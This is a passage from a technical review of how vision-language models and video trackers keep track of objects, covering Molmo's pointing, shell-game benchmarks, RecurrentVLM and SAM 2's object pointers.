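The model's own mistakes mostly arise when it chooses the next panel. On longer strips with ten panels and seven matching shapes, it wrote 75.8 per cent of the lists without an error, and its most common error was to skip a shape. A probe could still read the last panel correctly from the comma in 92.1 per cent of skips, compared with 97.5 per cent of correct answers. But the gaze heads gave their largest weight to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent of skips, compared with 95.6 per cent of correct answers. The researchers couldn't find a small set of heads that makes this choice, which seems spread over layers 20 to 25.

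### Pointing by written coordinates

Some models, such as Molmo-7B, are trained to "point", which means writing the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each object they refer to. When Molmo-7B counts the boats in a photograph, for example, it first lists a pair of coordinates for each boat.

Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo's attention layers while it wrote lists of coordinates. For each pair of coordinates, the attention weight was concentrated on a single object, and it moved to the next object with the next pair. The centre of the weight was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19. Molmo's training rewarded it for the coordinates, not for where its heads attended, so it must have learned to search this way as a means of writing them.

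To test whether the search determines the coordinates, they took the attention weights from one point in the list and used them at another. This made the model more likely to write the coordinates of the point the weights came from, and again the effect was greatest in layer 19. A group of heads in that layer, which they call search heads, accounts for much of the effect.

These exchanges also show how Molmo keeps its place in a list. When Haputhanthri and colleagues exchanged the weights of two points, the model wrote the earlier object late in the list and then continued from the furthest object it had reached, not from the one it had just written. Suppose it would normally go through eight objects in order. If it gets the weights for object 2 when it should be writing object 5, it repeats 2 and then goes on to 5. If it gets the weights for object 5 when it should be writing object 2, it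 writes 5 and goes on to 6, leaving out the objects in between. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, tends to go back for panels it has missed, but the tasks are too different to tell whether the models really differ.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained three other models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) to point. They report that this eliminated binding errors in counting and visual search, and that the models could then handle kinds of images they hadn't seen in training. Pointing might help because a query for one place, unlike a query for a description, gives little weight to similar objects elsewhere. But writing coordinates also gives a model more steps to compute its answer, so better scores alone wouldn't show that the models improved because they searched for one object at a time.

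A written coordinate is the most explicit kind of location code. A model can use it directly when generating later tokens, whereas Qwen3-VL has to work out which panel a letter refers to. But nothing updates the coordinate once the model has written it.

### A pointer to a place or to an object

By the four criteria, a position ID is a fairly good pointer to a place. It doesn't encode what is at that place, and it returns whatever letter or colour the current image has there. It also separates duplicates, since the model can list the letters inside four hearts one by one.

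How much the gaze heads depend on a panel's description, as well as its place, varies with the task. Panel 2 of the target in the two-strip example contains a circle, which neither question asks for, but patching the gaze heads' queries usually made the model read from such a panel. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found that the description mattered much more when the model was listing the letters inside one kind of shape. Patched queries sent it to a new panel in 88.2 per cent of cases if the panel contained the right shape, but in only 22.4 per cent if it contained another. The second figure rose to 85.1 per cent when the gaze heads also read the source's keys for that panel, which held the right shape in the source. In this task, the gaze heads' queries apparently combine a place with a description, as in the earlier example of a query with both index and content.

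Two of the experiments changed where objects appeared, but they used separate images for the two arrangements, so they did not test whether the code stays with an object as it moves. When Assouel and colleagues swapped two objects, the position ID stayed with the place. In the test of the cursor, the letter T changed panels, and the cursor followed it only because the binding heads searched for T again.

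When an object moves, a pointer to it would have to follow its path to the new place, without searching for it. A still image contains no path, so a model would give the same answer whether it used a code for the object or a code for the object's place.

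## Following identical objects through video

Video can distinguish a code for an object from a code for a place only if the objects look the same, as they do in the human tracking experiments. If a red cup and a blue cup swap places, a model can ignore the motion and find the red cup by its color in the last frame.

A model that reliably picks the right one of several identical cups is not relying on a description of the cup's appearance. It could still be following a pointer, updating a location, or calculating the final position from a list of moves without working out the positions in between. Failure is less informative, because a model may also fail if it misses the start of the video or gets too few frames.

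### Dots that cross and shapes that change

In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) gave artificial agents a multiple object tracking task. They built a simulated laboratory inside a 3D game, where an agent stands in front of a monitor and responds by looking at part of the screen. People can do the same tasks with a mouse. Their agents didn't understand language, so the agents had to learn each task from rewards for correct trials.

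*Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (Linsley, Malik and colleagues, 2021) introduced the PathTracker task. One dot starts in a red marker and wanders along a smooth curve among up to 25 identical dots. The viewer has to say whether that dot or another one ends in a blue marker. Unlike Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses, these dots can pass through each other.

Linsley and colleagues trained several video networks on 20,000 clips with 14 distractors. On 32-frame clips, most of the convolutional networks and a pretrained transformer called TimeSformer matched human accuracy. None of them matched it with 25 distractors, and all did much worse on 64-frame clips. People did about equally well at both lengths.

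The only model to rival people throughout was the Index-and-Track circuit, a recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues based on theories of how the brain processes motion. It carries a state from each frame to the next. At every place in the image, it has excitatory and inhibitory units that keep some of their activity, and other units that learn to mark the places that matter. These marks followed the target until it crossed another dot, and then followed both dots.

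A pointer to one individual shouldn't split in two. The circuit seems to keep a list of places where the target might be, which is a reasonable way to handle a crossing but loses track of which dot is which. Its mistakes closely matched people's, and Linsley and colleagues conclude that people use a similar strategy. But both might fail on the same clips just because those clips have the most confusing crossings.

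The circuit also helped with natural videos. Linsley and colleagues added it to TransT, a tracker that searches each frame for something that looks like the target. When they inverted the colours of random frames, the circuit raised the tracker's average overlap with the target from 57.5 to 62.5 per cent. On unaltered videos, the overlap stayed at about 72 per cent.

In *Tracking Objects That Change in Appearance with Phase Synchrony*, Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues (2024) made the objects change colour and shape as they moved. They trained networks on objects with colours from one half of the spectrum. The standard networks fell to near chance when tested on colours from the other half, so they had evidently learned to rely on colour, even though it isn't needed to follow an object's path. People were right 92 per cent of the time when colour and shape both changed, but only 79 per cent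 when all the objects looked the same throughout, so people also use appearance when they can, even if it is changing.

Muzellec and colleagues modified the Index-and-Track circuit so that some of its units hold complex numbers, of the form

m·e^(iθ)

The size m can represent what is at a place, and the phase θ, an angle, can represent which object it belongs to. The idea comes from a theory that neurons which fire in time with each other represent the same object. During training, they added a penalty for phases that differ within an object or coincide between objects:

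L = ½[(1/G) Σ V_l + (1/2G) |Σ e^(iθ_l)|²]

Here G is the number of groups, V_l is the spread of phases within group l, and θ_l is the group's average phase. Suppose there are two groups, the target and everything else, and the phases within each group are equal. The penalty is then zero if the two groups have opposite phases and 0.5 if they have the same phase.

The new network came closer to human accuracy than any other, especially with unfamiliar colours. The target kept a distinct phase while its colour and shape changed in clips the network got right, but the target's phase jumped from one object to another in clips it got wrong. This phase is very similar to the index b in the formula for a key, since it stays with the object and doesn't describe it. However, the training penalty encouraged the network to use phase this way, so the network didn't discover the scheme unaided. Muzellec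 and colleagues also inferred the phase's role mainly from pictures of the network's internal states. A stronger test would be to give a distractor the target's phase halfway through a clip and check whether the network's answer changes to match.

### The shell game

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models can track one of three identical objects as they swap places. Its benchmark, VET-Bench, has 50 videos in which a ball goes under one of three identical cups and 50 in which a queen turns face down among three identical cards. Each video then shows five two-second swaps. No single frame shows where the target is or which two objects are changing places.

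Every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and other models that reason before answering, scored close to 33 per cent, the same as guessing. Most models were nearly perfect when there were no swaps, but did much worse after even one. With only two cups, they were right about half the time, again no better than guessing.

Some models named a cup without explanation. Others described the shuffle vaguely and assumed that the ball was back where it started. Gemini 3 Pro usually wrote a coherent list of swaps, but the list often included swaps that hadn't happened. In another benchmark, where arrows on the frames show which cups to swap, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 per cent. For models that reason in writing, much of the difficulty seems to be in seeing the swaps rather than working out their consequences.

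Models had looked better on an older benchmark, the Perception Test. It includes filmed cup games, but in some of them the cups are transparent or look different from one another, and a few end by showing the ball. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on the full dataset. After Liu and Lee removed the clips with such cues, the model scored 36 per cent on the 107 remaining cup games, and 31 per cent on the 65 clips with three cups and at least one swap.

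The fall from 80 to 31 per cent probably overstates the effect of the cues. A score of 36 per cent on 107 clips is 39 right answers. The filtering had removed 82 of the original 189 cup games, and even if the model had got all 82 right, it would have scored only 64 per cent on all 189 (assuming one question per clip). The 80 per cent therefore seems to be its score on the entire Perception Test, most of which doesn't involve cups. The lower scores still show that the model couldn't follow a cup without such cues.

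### Why five objects are harder than three

Liu and Lee also argue that transformers have a basic limitation in tracking identical objects. They prove that the task is NC¹-complete when the number of objects is fixed at five or more, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. Circuits can solve the problems in this class with a number of successive steps that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of steps, and earlier work places the problems it can solve in a class called TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, no such transformer can track five identical objects through videos of every length unless it writes down intermediate results.

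Liu and Lee first show that tracking is in NC¹, assuming that objects move so little between frames that the nearest object in the next frame is always the right match. Each pair of consecutive frames then gives a permutation, a record of which object went where. A circuit can combine T permutations in about log₂T rounds by merging neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Liu and Lee then show that tracking is as hard as anything in NC¹ by turning any sequence of swaps among five items into a video. Theorists already knew that deciding whether such a sequence restores the original order is NC¹-complete.

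The theorem is about the harder problem of whether every object returns to its starting place, while the game involves only one object. But a network that could follow any single object could follow each of the five, and so could solve the harder problem too.

With three cups, there is a shortcut. Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. Swapping places i and j moves the cup at place x to i + j − x, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 3. This works even for the cup that stays still. For example, swapping places 0 and 1 sends the cup at place 2 to −1, which has the remainder 2. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the sums i + j for successive swaps, the ball's place after n swaps is

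x_n = c_n − c_(n−1) + c_(n−2) − … ± x₀ (mod 3)

Suppose the ball starts on the left, and the swaps are left with middle, middle with right, and left with right. The sums are 1, 3 and 2. The ball moves to the middle, then to the right, then back to the left. The formula gives 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 0, which is also the left.

A network could add all these terms at once and identify the right cup without any internal state that follows the ball. Liu and Lee accept that games with fewer than five objects may allow shortcuts. Their theorem also concerns videos of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain why models fail on VET-Bench, which has five swaps.

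They also suggest that the rule is hard to learn because a single swap gives little information about the answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos labeled with only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the data it still did no better than chance. More informative training made a large difference.

### Writing the position down

A network can take more steps by writing the object's position as it goes. Molmo2, a vision-language model, can already write an object's coordinates every half-second, but when asked where the queen ended up, it answers "left" or "right" without tracking her. Liu and Lee trained it to write the coordinates before answering, using only 300 invented text examples and no video. Its score on VET-Bench rose to 91 per cent.

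The written trajectory is a location code kept outside the network. Each new pair of coordinates gives the model a recent place to continue from, much as Qwen3-VL's cursor depends on the last letter it wrote. Most of the remaining errors were sudden jumps in the trajectory from one object to an identical one. An experimenter could test how much the model depends on the text by replacing one pair of coordinates with those of another cup. If the model continues from the wrong cup, it is following the written location, and if it returns to the right one, it has some other record of where that cup is.

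Liu and Lee suggest that people's eye movements have the same function as the written steps. Eye movements can't be the whole explanation, since Pylyshyn and Storm's viewers tracked objects while keeping their eyes almost still.

By November 2026, the best reasoning models could solve short shell games. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the general models asked for a direct answer stayed near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 got 96 per cent on the cup videos and 100 per cent on the card videos, and GPT-6 Sol got 84 and 92 per cent. But on cup videos with 16 swaps, Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol got 78 per cent.

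Ye and colleagues also used shell games from another benchmark, MET-Bench, in which each swap is shown as a single image, so there is no motion to follow. The standard games have ten swaps, and the team also made games with 50.

Longer games should be harder even if a model is equally careful throughout, since it has more chances to slip. Suppose each swap carries the same small risk of putting the ball under one of the two wrong cups at random. The chance of being right after n swaps is then

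1/3 + (2/3)λⁿ

where λ is a little below one. We can work out λ from the short games and use it to predict the long ones.

| Model and game | Short games | Predicted for long games | Measured on long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, cups, 5 and 16 swaps | 96% | 88% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shells, 10 and 50 swaps | 98% | 89% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, cups, 5 and 16 swaps | 84% | 61% | 78% |
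| GPT-6 Sol, shells, 10 and 50 swaps | 99% | 95% | 97% |

GPT-6 Sol did at least as well as the formula predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 did far worse, so occasional slips can't explain its results. Something else must go wrong in long games, such as losing count of the swaps or not getting enough usable frames, but Ye and colleagues don't identify the cause.

A newer model, GPT-6.1, does better still. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it got everything right on VET-Bench and 92.5 per cent on the 107 filmed cup games when using reasoning. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, because it got 91.3 per cent on mirror images of the films and made no mistakes on 56 new card videos. It used only about 125 tokens of reasoning per film, against 2,740 for GPT-5.5, which scored 68.2 per cent. But 125 tokens are enough to write down the ball's position after each of several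 swaps, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.1 tracks the ball internally.

### Carrying the position inside the network

Ye and colleagues wanted a model that could answer with a single token, which meant tracking the ball without writing out intermediate steps. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, which has eight attention layers and 24 other layers that keep a running summary of the input. They trained it on games with up to eight swaps of cups or cards, or up to 30 swaps of shells. The model had to give the ball's current position after every pair of video frames or every swap image, so it got feedback on each step instead of only on the final answer.

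This was enough for the short games, where the model scored 100 per cent on VET-Bench and 91.6 per cent on MET-Bench. It scored only 37 per cent on 16 swaps of cups and 38 per cent on 50 swaps of shells. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to read the ball's position from each layer after every swap of a shell game. The first layer where the position was readable moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps the position wasn't readable in any layer. This is what we would expect if the model updates the position one step at a time, since each step uses a layer.

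Ye and colleagues conclude that such models lack the right structure rather than enough data. But the permutations can also be combined in pairs, as in Liu and Lee's proof, which takes only six rounds for 50 swaps. The structure may allow this even though the model didn't learn it. The same kind of model, trained in another experiment on twice as much shell-game data, got at least 90 per cent right on games of up to 30 swaps, so the limit of about ten swaps can't be a fixed property of its eight attention layers. It still failed on games of 50 swaps, which were longer than any in training.

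Their remedy changes what an attention layer reads from the past. Normally, the layer computes the key for an earlier token from the vector x that entered the layer there. In the new model, RecurrentVLM, it uses the vector z that came out:

standard key: W·x
recurrent key: W·z

The values change in the same way. A layer can therefore read its own earlier results, and the ball's position can stay in one layer however many swaps there are. Tokens within the same pair of frames still use the standard keys and values, so the model can process them together.

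RecurrentVLM scored 100 per cent on VET-Bench, 99.6 per cent on MET-Bench and 91 per cent on 16 swaps of cups. On shells, it scored 99 per cent with 50 swaps and 84 per cent with 100. Running the whole standard model twice, which adds depth but carries nothing from frame to frame, gave only 42 per cent on the 50-swap games. Without the step-by-step feedback, RecurrentVLM stayed at chance.

Probes could read the ball's position after the fourth attention layer at every point in games of 100 swaps. Within that layer, they show how the model updates the position (the figures are the probes' accuracy on shell games):

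| Point in the fourth attention layer | Current swap | Previous position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| After the heads | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| After the feed-forward network | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The layer's input already encodes the swap. The heads fetch the ball's last position, and the layer then computes the new one. Other experiments show that the model uses this information, which probes alone can't show. Switching off any one of six heads in this layer lowered accuracy on 50-swap games to between 28 and 57 per cent. Turning off the recurrence in this layer alone left the model near chance late in the game, whereas turning it off in all the later layers did almost no harm.

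In the state-transfer experiment, Ye and colleagues paused one game and replaced the model's stored recurrent keys and values with those from another game. This switched 98 per cent of the answers to those for the other game. Copying only the most recent group of frames switched 83 per cent, and copying the running summaries in the other 24 layers switched none. So the stored keys and values determine where the model places the ball, and most of the relevant information comes from the most recent frames.

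Keeping the latest state makes some questions harder to answer. After training on the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM scored 5.8 percentage points higher than the standard model on questions about misleading actions, where the result of the action matters, but 7.7 points lower on questions about the order of events. Returning an object's current properties is an advantage under the four criteria for a pointer, but answering a question about the past requires the object's earlier properties.

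### Leaving the tracking to another program

Yang and colleagues instead have the vision-language model identify the target once and another program follow it. Their system, Track, Then Bind, uses the video tracker SAM 2.1 to follow every cup and draws a number on each. It asks the vision-language model which numbered cup the ball is under just after the ball disappears. At the end, it gives the model that cup's location in a sentence, and the model answers without seeing the video again.

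With Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores near chance by itself, the system solved every game in VET-Bench. This result depended on the division of labour. When Yang and colleagues kept the numbered cups but asked where the ball was at the end, the score on the cup videos fell to 28 per cent. When they asked the original question but let the model see the video again before answering, the score fell to 38 per cent, apparently because the model relied on its own interpretation of the shuffle instead of the correct facts from the tracker.

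The cup's number is a good candidate for a pointer. An event at the start attaches it to one cup, it doesn't describe the cup's appearance or location, and identical cups have different numbers. But the model can't follow the number without the tracker's record of where each number is, so the pointer belongs to the model and tracker together. Whether the tracker follows individual cups or finds the best match in each frame depends on how the tracker works.

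On the filmed cup games, Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 33.6 to 51.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues inspected 38 errors that came from choosing or tracking a cup, and the chosen number never moved to a different cup. Either the model had chosen the wrong cup at the start, or the tracker had lost one of the others. The answer is a place in a row, such as "first from the left", so losing another cup can make it wrong even if the pointer stays on the right cup.

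The extra program lowered GPT-6.1's score on the filmed games from 92.5 per cent to 71.0 per cent, and 26 of the model's 31 errors came from choosing or tracking the cup.

### A pointer, or a description kept up to date?

RecurrentVLM seems to carry the ball's location from swap to swap. That would be an updated location code, which gave the same results as a pointer in all the earlier test cases. But the model might instead store which cup has the ball and, separately, where each cup is. The probes would find the ball's location either way, because it can be worked out from those two facts. The state transfer doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because it copied everything the model had stored.

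An experimenter could separate them by copying only the part of the state that represents the ball. Number the cups by their starting places, and pause two games at these points:

| Game | Left | Middle | Right | The ball is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 1 | Cup 1 |
| Target | Cup 1 | Cup 3 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 |

After the copy, the target game continues with a swap of the left and middle cups. If the copied state encodes "right", the model should output "right". If it encodes "cup 1", the model should output "middle", where cup 1 moved in the swap. If the copy has no effect, the model should output "left". The hard part would be isolating the part of the state to copy. Averaging over many games in which the ball's cup and its place vary independently might work.

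An answer of "right" would show that the model has a location code, but whether that code works as a pointer depends on how the model updates it. In the shell games where Ye and colleagues used their probes, the images contain no path, so the model must recognise which places a swap involves and apply a rule, much as a program rewrites an address whenever the data moves. In that sense the model has a pointer, but it works only for the kinds of move the model has learned.

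The cups in the videos move along visible paths, and three new kinds of clip would show whether the model uses those paths. In each clip, the ball is under one of the moving cups. In the first, two cups of different colours swap places and gradually exchange colours on the way. In the second, two identical cups start to swap but turn back halfway. In the third, all three cups are identical and move round by one place at the same time, which no single swap can produce.

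| Clip | Updating by path | Updating by colour | Updating by type of swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with exchange of colours | New place | Old place | New place |
| Swap that turns back | Old place | No way to tell | Probably the other cup's place |
| All three cups move round | New place | No way to tell | No rule that fits |

A model that gave the answers in the "path" column would have a pointer to the cup by the earlier standard for updated locations, while one that relied on colour would have only a description. A model that failed only when the cups turned back or moved round would be recording the state of a familiar game correctly without following any particular cup. Training on clips of those movements would invalidate the test, because the model could then learn a rule for each movement.

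## Networks designed to keep track of objects

Researchers have to infer from experiments how RecurrentVLM represents the ball, because nobody designed that representation. In networks built for tracking, the designers choose at least part of how objects are represented. They give each object its own vector and decide how that vector passes from frame to frame. But training determines most of what the vector contains, so a vector that its designers call a pointer may turn out to be a description.

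### One vector per object

*TrackFormer* (Meinhardt, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) and *MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) both build on a detection transformer, a network that finds the objects in a single image. The detection transformer has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, which gather information from the image and from each other through attention layers. Small networks then turn each resulting vector into either a box around an object and a class such as "person", or a "no object" label.

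To follow an object, both teams feed its resulting vector back in as a query for the next frame. They call it a track query. If q_i(t) is the vector for object i after frame t, then

q_i(t) = F(q_i(t − 1), the other queries, frame t)

and the object's box in frame t comes from q_i(t). All the boxes that come from one query form one track.

The number of a track is only bookkeeping outside the network, so whatever keeps two tracks apart must be in the vectors.

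Meinhardt and colleagues describe a track query as a representation of an object's identity and location, while Zeng and colleagues report that their track queries learn position and appearance together. TrackFormer keeps a lost query for a limited number of frames in case the object returns, but Meinhardt and colleagues explain that the query's spatial information makes it unsuitable for long occlusions in which the object moves far. This suggests that location matters a good deal, since a query that described only a person's clothes wouldn't have this problem.

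MOTR's training rule comes close to the definition of a pointer. Once a query has found a new object, its boxes in later frames count as right only if they fit that same object, not a similar one nearby. The rule rewards the network for staying with one object but doesn't specify how. Matching by colour would work as long as the objects differ in colour.

The length of the training clips also matters. TrackFormer trains on pairs of frames, in which a query made from one frame has to locate the same object in the other. A single frame shows which way an object was moving only through hints such as posture or blur, so the query contains little information that could distinguish two identical dancers when they cross. The queries also interact, which helps to keep two of them from following the same dancer, but TrackFormer's training doesn't teach them to store each dancer's direction. MOTR trains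 on clips of five frames and combines each query with its previous version, so it could learn about motion.

Zeng and colleagues tested MOTR on DanceTrack, a set of videos in which people look alike and move in varied ways. MOTR scored 6.5 points higher than ByteTrack, the best earlier tracker, on a measure of how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities, and 8.1 points higher on the part of the measure that concerns identity. ByteTrack detects people separately in each frame, then matches these detections across frames mainly by predicting each person's next position with a simple motion rule. So the gain suggests that MOTR has learned a better way to update locations, but not that its queries are independent of appearance.

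By the four criteria, a track query gives access to an object's current location, and it can separate duplicates while they are in different places. It depends on content, because appearance is part of what it learns. It is hard to tell from videos of pedestrians whether it would stay with an object that changed colour, because pedestrians' clothing rarely changes during a video.

### Separating location from appearance

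*End-to-end Tracking with a Multi-query Transformer* (Korbar and Zisserman, 2022) gives each object three queries instead of one. The location query encodes the object's last box, and the appearance query encodes what the object looked like. The joint query is the raw output vector from the previous frame, much like a track query. The tracker also uses detection queries to find new objects in every frame.

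They trained the appearance vector to be similar for the same object in consecutive frames and different from the vectors of all other objects. They reason that the vector has to leave out location to achieve this. That is plausible for objects that look different, but with exact duplicates, only location could make the vectors differ, so the training should teach the network to keep it.

Korbar and Zisserman tested each kind of query separately on one video of pedestrians to find out what it contributes. MOTA mainly measures how well a tracker covers the people in the video, and IDF1 measures how consistently it keeps their identities.

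| Queries | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Detection only | 55.9 | 54.7 |
| Location only | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| Joint only | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| All four kinds | 68.3 | 66.1 |

Location alone did somewhat better than appearance alone, and a joint query that could contain both was hardly better than location. The version with location queries may still have used appearance, because every query also produces an appearance vector, which the tracker normally uses to confirm that it has the right person. Part of the large gain from using all four kinds of query comes from the detection queries, which can pick up people the other queries have missed, rather than from combining location with appearance.

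The version in the bottom row learned how much weight to give each query. It scored higher than a version with fixed roles, in which only the location query supplied the box and only the appearance query confirmed the identity. The fixed version had a MOTA of 65.7 and an IDF1 of 64.6.

Korbar and Zisserman also varied how many past appearances the tracker kept. MOTA was 67.1 when the tracker compared each person with their appearance in the first frame of the track, and 68.3 when it used the latest frame. MOTA rose to 70.0 when the tracker kept the first frame and the last five and accepted the closest match. Keeping several descriptions lets the tracker tolerate more change in appearance, but it still identifies people by matching descriptions.

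The tracker also improved when it delayed its decision in unclear cases. It kept up to five candidates for the same track and later chose the one it had followed for longest, which raised MOTA from 68.3 to 70.4 and IDF1 from 66.1 to 68.4. The Index-and-Track circuit did something similar when two dots crossed. Delaying the decision helps if the candidates later become easier to tell apart, but identical objects never become easier to tell apart by appearance.

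### What SAM 2 remembers

The system that solved VET-Bench by drawing numbers on the cups used SAM 2.1 to follow them, so it could track a cup only as well as SAM 2.1 could. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) designed the model to outline any object a user clicks on and to continue the outline, called a mask, through the rest of the video.

SAM 2 stores separate records of past frames, whereas MOTR keeps a single running state for each object. For the frame with the click and each of up to six recent frames, SAM 2 keeps a map that combines the image's features with the mask. When a new frame arrives, attention layers add information from these maps to the features at every place in the image, and a decoder then draws the new mask. The recent maps also include a code for their order in time, which lets the model represent short-term motion. Ravi and colleagues tried passing the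 memories through a recurrent network first, but this gave no general improvement.

For each frame, SAM 2 also stores a vector of 256 numbers, which its developers call an object pointer. *3AM* (2026), which builds on SAM 2.1, reports that the memory holds up to 16 of these vectors and that each object has its own memory. Ravi and colleagues tested a smaller version of the model with and without object pointers. They scored how well the predicted masks fit the true ones, out of 100.

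| Videos | Without object pointers | With object pointers |
|---|---|---|
| SA-V, the developers' own set | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| LVOSv2, long videos | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| MOSE, crowded scenes | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Average of nine sets not used in training | 70.9 | 70.7 |

SAM 2 can evidently track objects quite well without object pointers, using the maps alone. The pointer vectors helped most on the developers' own videos and on long ones. They may help on long videos only because the model keeps more vectors than maps, so its memory goes further back. The benefit would then come from the longer memory, regardless of what the vectors contain.

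### Is the "object pointer" a pointer?

Ravi and colleagues describe the vector as holding "high-level semantic information" about the object. They give it no position code in the attention layers because, they say, it doesn't correspond to a particular place. On this account, the vector is a description of what the object is like.

In *An Analysis of Data Transformation Effects on Segment Anything 2*, Bromley, Moore and colleagues (2025) describe it instead as a representation of the object's current location. They trained a small network to compute the object's box from the vector alone. The boxes roughly followed the object's position and size, and their centres tended to be on the leading side of a moving object, so the vector may also contain information about motion. But the paper gives no accuracy figure, and the small network may have partly memorised the example videos, because it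 was trained on the whole dataset they came from. As is usual with probes, the experiment also doesn't show that SAM 2 uses the location.

Other results from the same analysis suggest that the vector contains more than location. Bromley and colleagues compared a video of a car with a version in which they added a goat that covered the car to varying degrees. The more of the car the goat covered, the more the vector differed from the one for the original video. But the vectors also differed when the goat was in the picture but didn't cover the car at all. The car's location and shape were the same in both videos, so the vector must encode something else too.

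The two accounts are compatible, because the vector comes from the token that SAM 2 uses to draw the mask. SAM 2 takes most of its mask decoder from an earlier model for still images, which turns such a token into a simple classifier and applies it to every place in the picture. The token must therefore contain whatever distinguishes the object from everything else in that frame. Colour or texture may be enough if the objects differ, but for identical objects the token needs something related to place. A new goat changes what the token has to exclude, which would explain why the vector changes too. Even without the position code, the vector's own entries can encode a location.

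Medical scans provide more direct evidence that object pointers carry descriptive content. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) fine-tuned SAM 2 to outline tumours, treating successive slices through the body as video frames. They averaged each patient's object pointers across the slices with a tumour, then trained a linear classifier to tell from this average whether the patient had melanoma, lymphoma or lung cancer. Across 489 patients, the classifier scored 0.781 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Location could explain some of this success, since lung tumours are mostly in the lungs, but the pointers also correlated with standard measures of the tumours' shape and texture.

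The vectors even seem to keep details that outlining doesn't require. Pistos and Papież rescaled the brightness of each slice separately, which removes differences in brightness between slices and between patients. The outlines were almost as good as before, but the type of cancer became noticeably harder to identify from the vectors. Fine-tuning on scans might have changed what the vectors contain, though they had trained this version of the model only to draw outlines.

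SAM 2's object pointer therefore fails the criterion of independence from content. It also fails the persistence criterion, because the model makes a new vector for every frame and leaves the old ones unchanged. If a red cup turns blue, the memory still contains vectors from when it was red. Together, the vectors are more like an object file than like the index that ties a file to its object.

The separate memory for each object is a better candidate for an index. The program never mixes the memories, so the records of two identical cups stay separate. But a memory's next record may describe a different cup from its last one. Ravi and colleagues note that SAM 2 processes each object separately, with no communication between them, so nothing prevents two memories from tracking the same cup.

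To test this causally, an experimenter could have the model track two identical cups in one video and swap only their object pointers, leaving the maps in place. If the masks switched cups, the object pointers would determine which cup the model follows. If they didn't, the maps would determine it, as the results without object pointers suggest. Either result would leave open whether the object pointers or maps distinguish the cups by anything other than their locations.

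### Helping SAM 2 with look-alikes

SAM 2 was trained partly on identical objects. Its developers repeated a training video in a two-by-two grid with a probability of 10 per cent, and chose an object in one of the quarters as the target. Each of the other quarters contained an exact copy of the target, so they argue that the model has to use cues such as motion or continuity in time. But the copies never change places, so storing which quarter the target is in would be enough. Ravi and colleagues report that the model still has difficulty with nearby objects that look alike, such as identical juggling balls, and suggest that it might need a more explicit model of motion.

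Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, reduced such mistakes by changing which frames SAM 2.1 stores, without retraining it. Half of the new memory holds recent frames, and the other half holds the first frame and up to three "anchor" frames in which a look-alike is visible and the mask correctly excludes it.

The program finds anchor frames using masks that SAM 2 rejects. SAM 2 proposes three masks for every frame and keeps the one it rates highest. Shortly before the tracker makes a mistake, one of the rejected masks often covers the look-alike. The program draws a box around the chosen mask and another around the chosen and rejected masks together. If the first box has less than 0.7 times the area of the second, the frame is a possible anchor. Suppose the target fills a box 10 units wide and 10 high, and a look-alike of the same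 size is to its right, with a 10-unit gap between them. The joint box is then 30 by 10, so the target's box has a third of its area and the frame qualifies. The program stores the frame only if tracking seems reliable, which requires a high rating for the chosen mask and a mask size close to the recent median.

The team tested the method on 180 videos in which large areas outside the target looked like the target. Robustness is the share of frames in which the tracker still had the target, and quality combines robustness with how well the mask fits the target.

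| Version | Quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 0.649 | 0.887 |
| Stores no frames in which it finds no target | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| Also stores only every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.914 |
| Also adds anchors whenever tracking is reliable | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Adds anchors whenever there is a look-alike instead | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| Adds anchors only when both conditions hold | 0.694 | 0.944 |

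The full method halved the share of frames in which the tracker had lost its target, from 11.3 to 5.6 per cent. Storing every frame with an apparent look-alike lowered quality, probably because some of those frames contained faulty masks, which the memory then repeated. Quality also fell, to 0.669, when Videnović and colleagues added a code for time to the anchor frames.

An anchor frame improves the tracker's description of the target by showing how the target differs from similar objects. If two runners wear the same shirt, for example, the frame might show that the target has white shoes and the other runner has black ones. If the runners looked exactly alike, the frame could show only where each one was at the time, which wouldn't help after they changed places. The 180 videos contain similar but not necessarily identical objects, so the improvement doesn't show that the tracker can follow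 an individual object when descriptions can't distinguish it from others.

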